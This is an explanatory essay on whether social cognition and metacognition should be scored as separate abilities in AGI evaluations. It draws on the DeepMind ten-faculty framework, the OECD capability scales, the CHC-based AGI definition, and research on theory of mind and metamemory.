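# Social cognition and metacognition as dimensions of general intelligence in AI evaluation

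## What social cognition and metacognition are, and what it means to test for them

Social cognition is the ability to process social information and respond appropriately in social situations. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own cognitive processes and the ability to monitor and control them. Psychologists have long studied both in people. Both now matter to researchers who want to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive abilities, though definitions differ. These researchers disagree about whether the two abilities should have their own scores alongside reasoning and memory.

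An AI assistant can answer an ordinary question accurately and still fail at social cognition by misjudging what the user knows. Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue and gets an answer about the share of the blue that Rayleigh scattering causes at a solar zenith angle of 90°, with no explanation of what a solar zenith angle is. This example comes from *ELI-Why* (2025), a study of how useful language models' explanations are to their readers. Assistants also explain things that users already know. In *KnowSim* (2026), which tested nine assistants in conversation with simulated users, 68% of the points the assistants explained to users with intermediate knowledge were ones those users already knew well. The users were programs, so the figure applies to real conversations only to the extent that the simulated users resemble real ones.

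For metacognition, suppose a user asks an assistant what year two countries signed a minor treaty. The assistant gives a year that is off by a decade and, when asked if it is sure, says it is completely certain. Not having the date is a gap in memory, but claiming certainty is a metacognitive failure, because it leaves the user no way to tell this answer from the assistant's many correct ones. People make the same mistake. According to *Metacognition* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, when people reason in a hurry, the ease of coming up with an answer creates an illusion that it is right.

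### The parts of each ability

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for scoring AI systems on ten abilities, divides social cognition and metacognition into three parts each. Its definitions describe what a system can do, not how it does it, so they apply to both people and machines.

Social perception is reading social cues from faces, voices and posture. A host uses it when they see a guest glance at the clock and guess that she would like to leave. A system that receives only text does not get these cues directly, so tests of such a system mostly measure other parts of social cognition.

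Theory of mind is reasoning about what others believe, want, feel and intend. A man who has moved his flatmate's keys can work out that she will look for them on the hook where she left them, because she does not know that they have gone. (Psychologists call a test built on such a mistaken belief a false-belief task.)

Social skills are the ability to recognise and understand social norms and to act on them. For example, a colleague might wait until a meeting is over before pointing out the chairman's mistake. Burnell and colleagues include cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion among these skills. They note that deception and persuasion could count as harmful capabilities in some contexts, so a high score for social cognition is not evidence of good character.

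Metacognitive knowledge is what one knows about one's own abilities, limits and habits, such as being bad with names. Metacognitive monitoring is keeping track of one's thinking as it happens, such as sensing halfway through a sum that a step has gone wrong. It includes judging how likely an answer is to be right, how well one has learned something, and where one got a piece of information. Metacognitive control is using this knowledge and monitoring to change what one does, as when a student stops studying a chapter she has mastered and moves on to one she doesn't know well yet.

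### Where the ideas come from

The question of whether social ability is a separate kind of intelligence is at least a century old. In the magazine article *Intelligence and Its Uses*, Thorndike (1920) divided intelligence into mechanical, social and abstract kinds, and defined social intelligence as "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls". He thought that a person's ability is fairly consistent within each kind but much less so across kinds. He wrote that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman for lack of social intelligence, whereas a successful politician would commonly have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man.

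Thorndike had much less to offer on measurement. He suggested showing a child photographs of women's faces and asking which lady is worried, or which one the child would ask for help, but he doubted his own suggestion. He thought social intelligence requires real people to respond to, time to adapt the response, and the use of face, voice and gesture, so it "eludes the formal standardized conditions of the testing laboratory". The objection applies more strongly to a written story followed by a multiple-choice question.

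The Open University's *Animal understanding of human goals and intentions* traces the term "theory of mind" to Premack and Woodruff's (1978) study of a chimpanzee. In their usage, an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe such states directly, and because attributing them allows predictions, especially about what others will do. Their definition covers one's own mind as well as other people's, so a framework that puts theory of mind under social cognition and self-knowledge under metacognition separates two abilities that they included under one term.

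Work on metacognition grew largely out of the study of memory. The psychologist John Flavell introduced the word "metamemory" in 1971 for the monitoring and control of one's own learning and remembering, and his 1979 article presented metacognition as a new area of research on how thinking develops. Burnell and colleagues cite that article for their account of metacognitive knowledge.

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, proposed a model, still used in the field, that splits cognition into two levels. The object level does ordinary cognitive work, such as memorising a word. The meta level contains a model of what is happening at the object level, but the object level has no model of the meta level. Monitoring is the upward flow of information that updates the meta level's model. Control is the downward flow that starts, continues or stops an activity at the object level. Nelson and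 Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

Their running example is a student preparing for an exam. She first decides how well she needs to know each item, allowing for what she expects to forget before the exam. She then studies an item and judges how well she knows it, which is monitoring. She uses that judgement to decide whether to spend more time on the item, which is control. If she judges that she is still below her target, she keeps studying the item, perhaps with a different method, and judges again. Otherwise she moves on to the next item.

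Monitoring can exist without control. Nelson and Narens compare such a mechanism to a spy, who has information about a system but no influence on it. An AI system might report low confidence in an answer and then act on the answer anyway, and a test that measured only reported confidence would miss this.

Human monitoring is also much less accurate than one might assume. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which people had to study each item until they were sure they would recall everything on a coming test, but they recalled only 49%. Each item got a single period of study, and the result might differ with repeated study. One possible reason for the error is that people judge an item while it is still in short-term memory, which is a poor guide to what they will remember later. Preliminary results at the time suggested that the judgements improve after a short delay.

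People make several kinds of judgement about their own memory, including how easy an item will be to learn, how well they have learned it, and whether they know something they cannot recall at the moment. Nelson and Narens report that these judgements do not correlate highly with one another, which they took as a sign that the judgements may reflect different aspects of memory. A single score for metacognition could therefore average over several things that vary independently.

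Because people misjudge themselves, Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own minds as potentially inaccurate. They compared introspection to a telescope. An early astronomer took what he saw through it at face value, while a specialist in optics examines the telescope itself to find out where it is accurate and where it distorts. Researchers can treat a language model's statements about itself in the same way, by comparing the model's stated confidence with its accuracy, without assuming anything about what produces those statements.

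### From a score to an ability

A tester has only a count of right answers. To infer an ability from that count, the tester must argue that the ability explains it better than anything else does. Premack and Woodruff's study shows how much a conclusion can depend on this argument.

Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach. After each tape she chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, where guessing would give about 12. All three errors were on one problem, in which the man had to unload heavy cement blocks from a box before he could move it.

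Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah understood what the man wanted and assumed that he knew how to get it. They also considered three other explanations. Sarah might have matched objects in the photograph to objects in the film, but they ruled this out by having the same objects appear in every scene. She might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the photograph that completed it, since she had often reached and climbed for things herself. Or she might have picked what she would have done in the man's place, without considering what he knew. Premack and Woodruff acknowledged that this first experiment could not settle the matter, and they proposed others. For example, if Sarah's choices changed depending on who the actor was, she could not simply be choosing what she would do herself.

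The argument about apes continued for decades. Heyes (1998) reviewed the later studies in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* and concluded that, in contrast to research on children, they had made no substantial progress. *Chimpanzee minds* describes the sceptical alternative, in which a chimpanzee may group pursed lips and bristling hair together as a threat display, learn that a charge tends to follow, and get out of the way without any idea that the other animal has a mind. Such a chimpanzee would predict behaviour well and could pass many tests designed to detect theory of mind.

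Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. The chimpanzee studies had low construct validity to the extent that learned patterns of behaviour could produce the same scores. The problem is at least as serious for a language model, which has learned from enormous amounts of text about what people do and say.

A model's training data may contain test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Thorndike recognised a similar problem in people and wanted to lower the score of anyone who had practised on the same or similar tests. When a developer does not disclose a model's training data, outsiders can hardly work out how much to lower its score. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend keeping test items private.

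Interpreting a score also requires a comparison. A human baseline is the set of scores that a defined group of people obtain on the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The choice of group affects the result. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms. Thorndike also used percentiles, and the comparison group in his worked example was white fifteen-year-olds.

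The same conditions are hard to arrange because models are always tested inside a harness, the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools and memory and runs the loop that feeds it input. Burnell and colleagues say that crediting a model with what its harness adds is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still favour testing the whole system, because its components are increasingly hard to separate and people will use them together. The difficulty is acute for metacognition, because a harness can include an instruction to check every answer before giving it. If the model then catches errors, some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the instruction.

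Small changes in how a test is presented can affect results as much as tools do. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) studies models that play a character and reveal things the character could not know. Most of the models answered correctly when the researchers asked them directly what the character had access to, but then revealed the information in dialogue. Changing only the layout of the scene description in the prompt moved the result for one model, Gemma-4-31B, from 0 to 62 percentage points. A tester who used only the direct questions, or only one of the layouts, would have judged the model's understanding of other minds differently. Results can also change when a test is repeated, since AI systems often respond differently to the same task.

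### Three views

Burnell and colleagues would score social cognition and metacognition separately because they think a system with a serious weakness in either is likely to fail at some real tasks that most people can manage, however well it reasons and remembers.

Others might include the two abilities under the remaining items on the list, or leave them out. On this view, theory of mind is ordinary reasoning applied to people, and self-knowledge is part of knowledge about the world. Burnell and colleagues concede that metacognitive knowledge could be a special case of world knowledge. They also note that some researchers class metacognitive control as an executive function, alongside other abilities that direct behaviour toward a goal, such as planning and self-restraint.

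A more basic doubt is whether the tests measure the same abilities in machines as in people. Psychologists developed them for people, and where a child needs theory of mind to answer a question, a machine may rely on something else. Someone with this doubt can agree that both abilities matter to general intelligence and still not accept a model's score as a measure of either.

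## The case for counting both as separate abilities

The fullest argument for separate scores is the Google DeepMind framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026. It has ten faculties, or broad cognitive abilities. They regard eight of these, including metacognition, as building blocks of human cognition. Social cognition is one of the two composite faculties, which combine several building blocks.

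### The ten faculties

The other seven building blocks are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and executive functions. Generation means producing outputs, such as speech, text, movements or actions on a computer. Executive functions include planning, self-restraint and switching between tasks. The second composite faculty is problem solving, which includes mathematics, coding, everyday common sense and scientific discovery.

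Social cognition is composite because a social situation calls on many faculties at once. Suppose a woman is telling a friend that his business plan will not work. She has to notice how he is taking the news, remember how much of his savings he has put in, work out what he wrongly believes about the market, hold back the blunt remark that first occurs to her, and find better words. A system might do well on separate tests of perception, memory, reasoning, executive functions and generation and still be unable to combine these abilities in a conversation.

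A low score for social cognition can have several causes. If the system also scores low on memory, poor memory may be the whole explanation. If its other scores are all high, the cause is more likely to be difficulty combining those faculties, or a specifically social weakness that the other tests miss. The social score is therefore most informative about systems that do well on everything else.

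Burnell and colleagues divide metacognition more finely than social cognition. They list four kinds of self-knowledge: knowing one's abilities and limits, how one learns, what one has in memory, and one's behavioural habits. They also divide monitoring into four parts, including noticing errors, and control into two, correcting errors and choosing how to study. Under social cognition, they name parts only for social skills. They list theory of mind as a single entry, although a system could plausibly be good at inferring beliefs and bad at inferring emotions.

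### From test results to a profile

In the first of the evaluation protocol's three stages, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues want each task to isolate one ability as far as possible, and they want an independent third party to audit the tasks and results. The tasks should range from those people find easy to those at the limit of human ability, because some tasks that are easy for people are hard for AI systems. They should also vary in format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the ability. A test of theory of mind might therefore mix multiple-choice questions about stories with open conversation and video.

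In the second stage, testers collect the human baseline. In the third, they work out the system's percentile within that baseline for each of the ten faculties. Together, these percentiles make up the system's cognitive profile.

A profile of separate scores prevents strengths from hiding weaknesses. A system could score at the 95th percentile of adults on eight faculties and at the 20th on social cognition and metacognition. Its average would be the 80th percentile, which sounds like a very capable person, even though four in five adults would outperform it at dealing with others and at knowing their own limits.

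Burnell and colleagues single out three profiles. A system below the human median on one or more faculties is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample in every faculty, but Burnell and colleagues would want to examine it further before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

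If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still less than half. Each faculty added to the list makes this standard stricter, so including social cognition and metacognition can determine whether a system counts as matching people.

The protocol doesn't specify how to combine many task results into one score per faculty. The simplest method is to average them. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers while accounting for each question's difficulty, might do better. Neither method determines how much persuasion should count relative to reading faces. A system that is excellent at persuasion and poor at reading faces could get a middling social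 cognition score that doesn't describe either ability.

Burnell and colleagues drew three hypothetical profiles but did not report one for any real system. They found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and Google DeepMind launched a public competition to help fill them. So their case for counting social cognition and metacognition as separate abilities rests on research on human cognition and on an argument about what happens to a system that lacks them.

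### What the main argument needs

Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties is likely to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They think there are good theoretical reasons for this. A system that cannot plan would probably struggle with long tasks of many steps, and one with poor social understanding would probably do badly in complex dealings with people. They also say that researchers still need to demonstrate these relationships empirically. When they announced the framework, they likewise presented the importance of the ten abilities as a hypothesis.

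They are more confident that a system which lags behind people on any of the ten abilities clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This is almost true by definition if general intelligence means having the abilities people have, because lacking one is then a shortfall, whether or not it affects the system's work. Someone who defines AGI by the work a system can do has no reason to accept the claim until there is evidence about real tasks.

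To justify a separate score for metacognition, its supporters must show that testing it reveals failures that scores for memory, reasoning and the other faculties would not have predicted. Even good evidence that weaknesses in an ability cause failures would not be enough. A system that could not count would also fail at tasks most people can do, but nobody proposes counting as an eleventh faculty, because tests of perception and mathematics already cover it.

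A test that counts right answers could plausibly give two systems the same score even though one is much more useful than the other. For example, two systems might each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The first is equally confident about every answer, while the second marks 25 answers as doubtful, including 18 of its 20 mistakes. A user of the second system who checks and corrects only those 25 answers is left with two mistakes. A user of the first must check all 100 answers or accept 20 mistakes.

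An equally clear example is harder to construct for social cognition because it combines several abilities. Two systems with the same memory and reasoning might still differ in whether they use what they know about a person at the right moment. But a critic could reply that one of them has weaker attention or planning, and that better tests of those faculties would have shown the difference.

An ability score measures what a system can do, but a system can also fail at a task because of what it tends to do. Burnell and colleagues call such tendencies propensities and leave them outside the ten faculties. An assistant may be able to work out that a user is upset and still carry on with its list of instructions, so the conversation would go badly despite a high social score. Partly for this reason, a profile cannot replace testing a system in its intended job, which Burnell and colleagues consider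 essential before deployment.

### The OECD's scales

The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the PISA tests of fifteen-year-olds, produced a similar list by a different method. It mainly wanted to help governments anticipate AI's effects on work and education, so its experts asked which abilities people use in their jobs. In June 2025 it published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI with human abilities. One covers social interaction and another covers metacognition and critical thinking.

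Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI researchers solved long ago (level 1) to performance equivalent to a human's in every respect (level 5). The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. As in the DeepMind framework, a system could not make up for poor social ability with excellent language.

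The table condenses the descriptions in the OECD report. The social scale describes how a system behaves, while the metacognition scale describes how much metacognition a task demands. A system's metacognition level is therefore set by the hardest kind of task it handles reliably.

| Level | Social interaction | Metacognition and critical thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows fixed scripts and detects that someone is present | Simple, familiar tasks, such as working out whether a soup recipe can be made without lactose and how long it will take |
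| 2 | Remembers past encounters, tells individuals apart and detects emotion from tone and context | Partly familiar tasks with missing information, such as doing a customer's weekly shopping and asking only when in doubt |
| 3 | Reads body language, infers intentions and manages simple group situations, such as taking turns at a junction | Tasks that require judging one's own knowledge, such as finding out how an unfamiliar door handle works |
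| 4 | Understands motives and roles in a group, and can decide when to interrupt or how to attract a waiter's attention | Ambiguous tasks in unfamiliar areas, such as deciding whether some paperwork is complete or someone needs to be asked |
| 5 | Fits into any social setting, learns new norms and can describe a scene from another's perspective | Long tasks with competing goals, where the system must decide when to delegate, improve its own skills or give up |

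The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* placed the best systems of November 2024 at level 2 on both the social and metacognitive scales. GPT-4o, then a leading language model, had a strong social memory but no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. Sony's robot dog AIBO was also at level 2 on the social scale. It had a body and a basic identity but was much worse than GPT-4o at solving social problems. On metacognition, the best language models could monitor their understanding and adjust their approach, but they struggled to take in unfamiliar information or evaluate their own knowledge.

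A separate chapter of the same OECD report rates GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3" on metacognition. The difference is small, but it shows how much the ratings depend on judgement. The experts had some test results for metacognition. These came from three existing sets of questions, on recognising which information is needed to answer a question, telling unknowable facts from known ones, and weighing conflicting evidence. The experts estimated how much metacognition each question required, much as the ADeLe scales rate the demands of test questions. They relied mostly on descriptions of example systems for social interaction, because few tests cover the whole ability.

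The social ratings also depend on what the OECD decided to include. Its experts think that full human social interaction involves a body, a lasting identity and interaction over time with others who also have bodies. A language model is therefore rated lower because of the kind of system it is, however well it understands the person it is writing to. Burnell and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by defining faculties by what a system can accomplish, although their social perception still includes reading faces and posture.

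The OECD's scales overlap as well. There is a scale for social interaction, but social ability also appears in the language and problem-solving scales. The OECD's chapter on the scales states that AI lacks theory of mind and cannot infer social intentions. Yet the OECD overview rates language models at level 3 for language, which includes advanced social reasoning, and level 3 of the problem-solving scale mentions theory of mind. Readers will therefore get different answers from different scales about whether the experts thought the language models of 2024 could reason about other minds.

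Level 5 is also an odd stand-in for human ability, because on the social scale it requires unlimited memory and the ability to resolve the most complex social situations instantly, abilities no person has. The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and lists this among the things to fix.

The level 2 ratings also describe AI as of late 2024, so they are a poor guide to systems released since. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* left "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to the next edition and promised an update in early 2026. As of June 2026, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page had a new measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, but no new edition of the ratings.

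*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares the indicators with the requirements of occupations, and finds AI furthest from jobs that require contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding, complex decisions and responsibility. This falls short of the empirical work that Burnell and colleagues ask for, because the comparison starts from the experts' ratings. If experts rate AI low on social interaction, jobs that need a lot of it will come out as distant from AI. The result helps to show how many kinds of work call for social ability, but it cannot show that systems with low social ratings fail at that work.

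### Earlier definitions of AGI

Metacognition has been part of some definitions of AGI for almost as long as the term has existed. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can reason with general knowledge. His definition includes neither metacognition nor social cognition. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", along with the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. The quoted requirement is recognisably metacognitive knowledge and control, but the definition does not refer to other people.

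*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), by Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues, gave social ability a clearer place. Its list of areas of competence that a human-level system should have included social interaction and, as a separate area, modelling oneself and others. The second area covered both self-awareness and theory of mind, much as Premack and Woodruff's original definition did. The paper also proposed testing systems in whole settings, such as a preschool, where they would need many competences together.

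*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) ranks systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. The top level, "superhuman", is for systems that outperform everyone. The OECD objected that outperforming everyone at every task is too abstract a standard to measure in practice. Morris and colleagues include metacognitive tasks in the range and regard metacognition as a prerequisite for generality, since a system must be able to learn an unfamiliar task or recognise that it needs help. Their main example of a metacognitive task, learning a new skill, would now fall mostly under learning in the ten-faculty list. They also thought that a test of AGI should cover interpersonal abilities.

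These precedents are weaker support than their number suggests, because the same people were involved in several of them. Shane Legg co-wrote the 2026 framework and *Levels of AGI*, and he suggested the title of Goertzel and Pennachin's book. Goertzel also co-wrote the 2012 paper. The precedents show that researchers in this tradition have long thought self-knowledge important and later added social ability. The definitions do not include the arguments needed to judge whether they were right.

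### The argument from social evolution

One such argument is that human intelligence exists largely because of social life. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey made it in *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976). He had watched gorillas in the wild, and their lives seemed easy. Food was plentiful, predators were few, and the gorillas spent much of the day eating, sleeping and playing. Yet apes do well on difficult problems in the laboratory, so Humphrey asked what they needed this ability for.

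Humphrey argued that apes evolved their intelligence to deal with one another. A young ape can learn what to eat and where to find it by copying its elders, so practical skills need little inventiveness. But the group that makes this learning possible also contains rivals. An ape that wants more than its share of food or mates must get it without breaking up the group on which it depends. It has to predict how others will respond, while they make predictions of their own. Humphrey compared this to chess, in which a plan must change with every move of the opponent. As some members become better at the game, the others come under pressure to improve, so intelligence keeps growing.

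Humphrey's argument that intelligence has a social origin explains a lot with few assumptions, but it is difficult to test. If it is right, primates with more complicated social lives should tend to have larger brains. *Primate Brain Size Is Predicted by Diet but Not Sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared more than 140 species and found that diet predicted brain size better than measures of social life did. This does not refute Humphrey, because brain size is a crude measure of intelligence and group size a crude measure of social complexity, but it does mean that his hypothesis is still contested.

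*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) provides more direct evidence about people. The researchers gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities, or working out which tool would do a job. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated way of opening a tube, following a pointing gesture to find a reward, or working out what an experimenter was trying to do.

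Children and chimpanzees both succeeded on about 68% of the physical trials, and orangutans on about 59%. On the social trials, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the two ape species about 33 to 36%. If people were simply more intelligent than apes in general, the children should have outperformed the chimpanzees on the physical trials too. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social abilities, which appear early and allow children to learn the rest of their culture's knowledge.

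De Waal and colleagues (2008) objected that the comparison was unfair because a human tested all the participants, so only the children were tested by a member of their own species. This could explain some of the social gap, since apes may be less interested in human gestures or less practised at reading them. It is less likely to explain why chimpanzees matched the children on the physical tasks, which a human also ran.

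Subjects can score about the same on physical tasks but differently on social ones. A tester who gave only the physical tasks would have concluded that a chimpanzee and a small child were about equally intelligent. This is a good reason for anyone designing a profile to test social ability directly, but it does not show that the same division exists in AI systems, which acquire their abilities in a very different way.

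Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023) extend the social view to machines in *A Social Path to Human-Like Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that researchers have been wrong to treat intelligence as a property of single agents. In their account, agents that compete, cooperate and learn from one another keep producing new problems and solutions, which give them experience a lone learner would never have. They think AI systems will increasingly need such a source of new data as they get better at absorbing existing data.

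This is mainly a proposal about how to build intelligent systems. Even if it is right and interaction is a good way to train a system, the trained system may not need social cognition. A programme that plays chess against copies of itself learns from an opponent without becoming socially skilled.

Humphrey's argument has the same gap. How an ability arose in one species does not determine what another kind of system needs to have it. Many biologists think feathers first served for warmth or display and only later for flight, but an aeroplane needs neither warmth nor display to fly. Similarly, social competition may have made our ancestors intelligent, but a machine may still reach the same general abilities through training that involves no rivals.

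Herrmann and colleagues' explanation of human abilities has a similar limit. Children need social skills early because they learn so much from other people. A language model also learns from other people, but by predicting their writing. It need not follow anyone's gaze or work out what a teacher is trying to show it, because the people who wrote the text had already done much of that work.

The remaining argument is that most human work takes place among people, and will for as long as people want things from one another. A system doing that work needs to understand what a client wants or why two departments disagree, however its abilities arose. This is essentially Burnell and colleagues' argument, and it needs the same evidence about real tasks. Evolutionary history gives reason to expect that social tasks make up a large share of what people do, but that is a weaker claim than that intelligence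 is fundamentally social.

### The argument from wisdom

For metacognition, the most developed argument starts from the problems that wise people handle well. *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (Johnson, Karimi, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines wisdom as the ability to deal with intractable problems. A problem can be intractable because its goals are ambiguous, nobody can assign sensible probabilities to the outcomes, it is new, small changes have large effects, or there are too many possibilities to compute.

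According to Johnson and colleagues, people use two kinds of strategy to deal with such problems. Task-level strategies act on the problem itself. They include rules of thumb, such as doing what worked last time, and stories that make sense of a confusing situation. But rules of thumb often conflict. Metacognitive strategies help a person decide which of them to trust, whether to look for more information and whose point of view is missing. The researchers give the example of a leading cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because she realises the colleague knows the patient's history better. She needs more than medical knowledge to do this, because she has to recognise the limits of what she knows.

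Johnson and colleagues think that AI research has concentrated on task-level strategies and neglected metacognition. They link this neglect to four weaknesses in AI systems, which are unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, explain their decisions poorly, have trouble cooperating, and may act unsafely. Better metacognition could help with each. For example, a system that recognises an unfamiliar situation can slow down or ask for help, and a system that can report accurately how it reached a decision is easier for people to correct.

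This argument is a better guide than the evolutionary one to what a machine needs, because it starts from features of the problems to be solved. A machine with far more computing power than a person could search through more possibilities, but the extra power would not reveal what a client meant by an ambiguous request or supply a patient history the machine had never seen. Any system with limited information can benefit from identifying what information it lacks.

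It is less clear that the system needs a general ability to think about its own thinking. A navigation program can switch to another sensor when the first becomes unreliable because an engineer wrote a rule for that case. A trained model might learn thousands of cues for when to ask a question, without any broader knowledge of its limits. Johnson and colleagues can answer that such cues will fail in new situations, which are the ones that call for wisdom. Researchers could test this prediction by checking whether a system that asks for help appropriately in familiar tasks continues to do so in unfamiliar ones.

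The argument also sets a higher standard than the ten-faculty profile does. People often judge themselves poorly, like the overconfident students in Nelson and Narens's account, so a system could be above the human median for metacognition and still be badly wrong about its own limits. A hospital deciding when to let such a system act without a doctor would care less about its percentile than about how often it failed to notice that it needed a doctor.

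## The case for folding them into other abilities or leaving them out

People who agree that a generally intelligent system must deal with others and know its own limits may still see no need to score either ability separately. Some think other scores already cover both abilities. Others want to measure something more basic than a list of abilities, or only the work a system gets done.

### Inside a map of human abilities

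*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its choice of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which it calls the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. The designers of almost all major intelligence tests for individuals have drawn on this theory.

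The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain many test scores. Suppose researchers test many people on vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and jigsaw-like puzzles. People with high vocabulary scores usually know a lot of facts too, and people who are good at rotating shapes are usually good at the puzzles, but the first two scores are less closely related to the last two. This pattern suggests two abilities, one verbal and one visual, rather than four. Over a century of such studies has produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities, such as visually scanning a complex scene, below those.

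Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten components from the broad abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each counts for 10% of the overall score because they do not claim to know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on many other cognitive tests, but this may not be true of AI systems. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

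Neither social cognition nor metacognition is one of the ten components. Hendrycks and colleagues think the components already represent interpersonal skills, and they put avoiding hallucinations (false statements that a system produces as if it had recalled them) under memory retrieval. The table shows the most relevant items.

| Item | Component | Weight | Required result | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
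| Theory of mind | On-the-spot reasoning | 2% | Human-level accuracy on two sets of questions: 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench | 2% |
| Common sense, including how others would feel | General knowledge | 2% | More than 85% on a test of physical common sense and more than 80% on one of moral common sense | 2% |
| Perception, including emotions in faces | Visual processing | 4% | Proficiency at five image and video tasks (proficiency at only one earns 2%) | 2% |
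| Avoiding hallucinations | Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | A hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, without web search | 0% |

Theory of mind therefore accounts for 2 percentage points of the total, and avoiding hallucinations for 4. A system that failed both items and passed everything else would score 94%. It would lose another 2 points if it failed the moral common-sense test, which gives no partial credit, and 2 more if it could not read faces. Two further items, worth 1 point each, partly test whether a system recognises that a document or film does not contain the answer to a question. A system that lost all of these points would still score 88%.

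These small weights affect how close a system appears to be to AGI, but not whether it counts as AGI. That requires a score of 100%, so a system that failed only theory of mind would fall short at 98%. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend reporting the separate component scores, since a system could score 90% overall and have no long-term memory. But someone who saw 8 out of 10 for reasoning and 6 out of 10 for memory retrieval would need the narrower item scores to learn that the first gap was social and the second metacognitive.

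An ability missing from the list cannot affect the verdict. No item requires a system to negotiate, win someone's trust or state how confident it is. The hallucination item comes closest to metacognition, because people avoid false recall partly by sensing that they do not know something. But a system can also lower its hallucination rate by knowing more, so a tester cannot tell from the rate alone whether it senses what it does not know.

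Hendrycks and colleagues favour narrow tests because strength in one ability can hide weakness in another. For example, a system that can hold a very long text in working memory may appear to have long-term memory when it has none. Similarly, a system may write so fluently in a social task that nobody notices it has misunderstood the other person. Testing the component abilities separately makes such weaknesses easier to find, but Burnell and colleagues' case for a separate score implies that a system might have all of them and still fail to combine them.

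CHC theory gives limited support for folding the two abilities into others. Hendrycks and colleagues match many of their items to specific narrow CHC abilities, but they name no match for theory of mind or for avoiding hallucinations. Their placement of these two items therefore seems to rest more on their judgement than on factor analysis.

Factor analysis also can detect only abilities that the tests measure and that people differ in. Almost every adult can work out that a flatmate will look for her keys where she left them, so adults would score nearly the same on an easy test of this, and their scores could not reveal a distinct ability. AI systems may differ from one another, or from people, on such questions.

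### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, using a general ability that would also help her learn other things. A developer can instead build chess knowledge into a program or give it unlimited practice, which Chollet describes as buying skill.

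He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His measure accounts for the range of tasks, how far they differ from what the system has met before, what it knew at the start, and how much experience it needed. If two systems reach the same level of skill, the more intelligent one is the one that started with the same knowledge but needed less practice, or needed the same practice but started with less knowledge.

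On this definition, knowledge of how people behave is prior knowledge, and a fair comparison has to control for it. Chollet lists theory of mind among the things people may know innately, along with a sense of number. He treats strategies for learning differently, because they are what he wants to measure. Metacognitive control, such as deciding what to study next, plausibly belongs with these strategies. A system that was good at it would learn faster and score higher, but nobody could tell from the score that metacognition was the reason.

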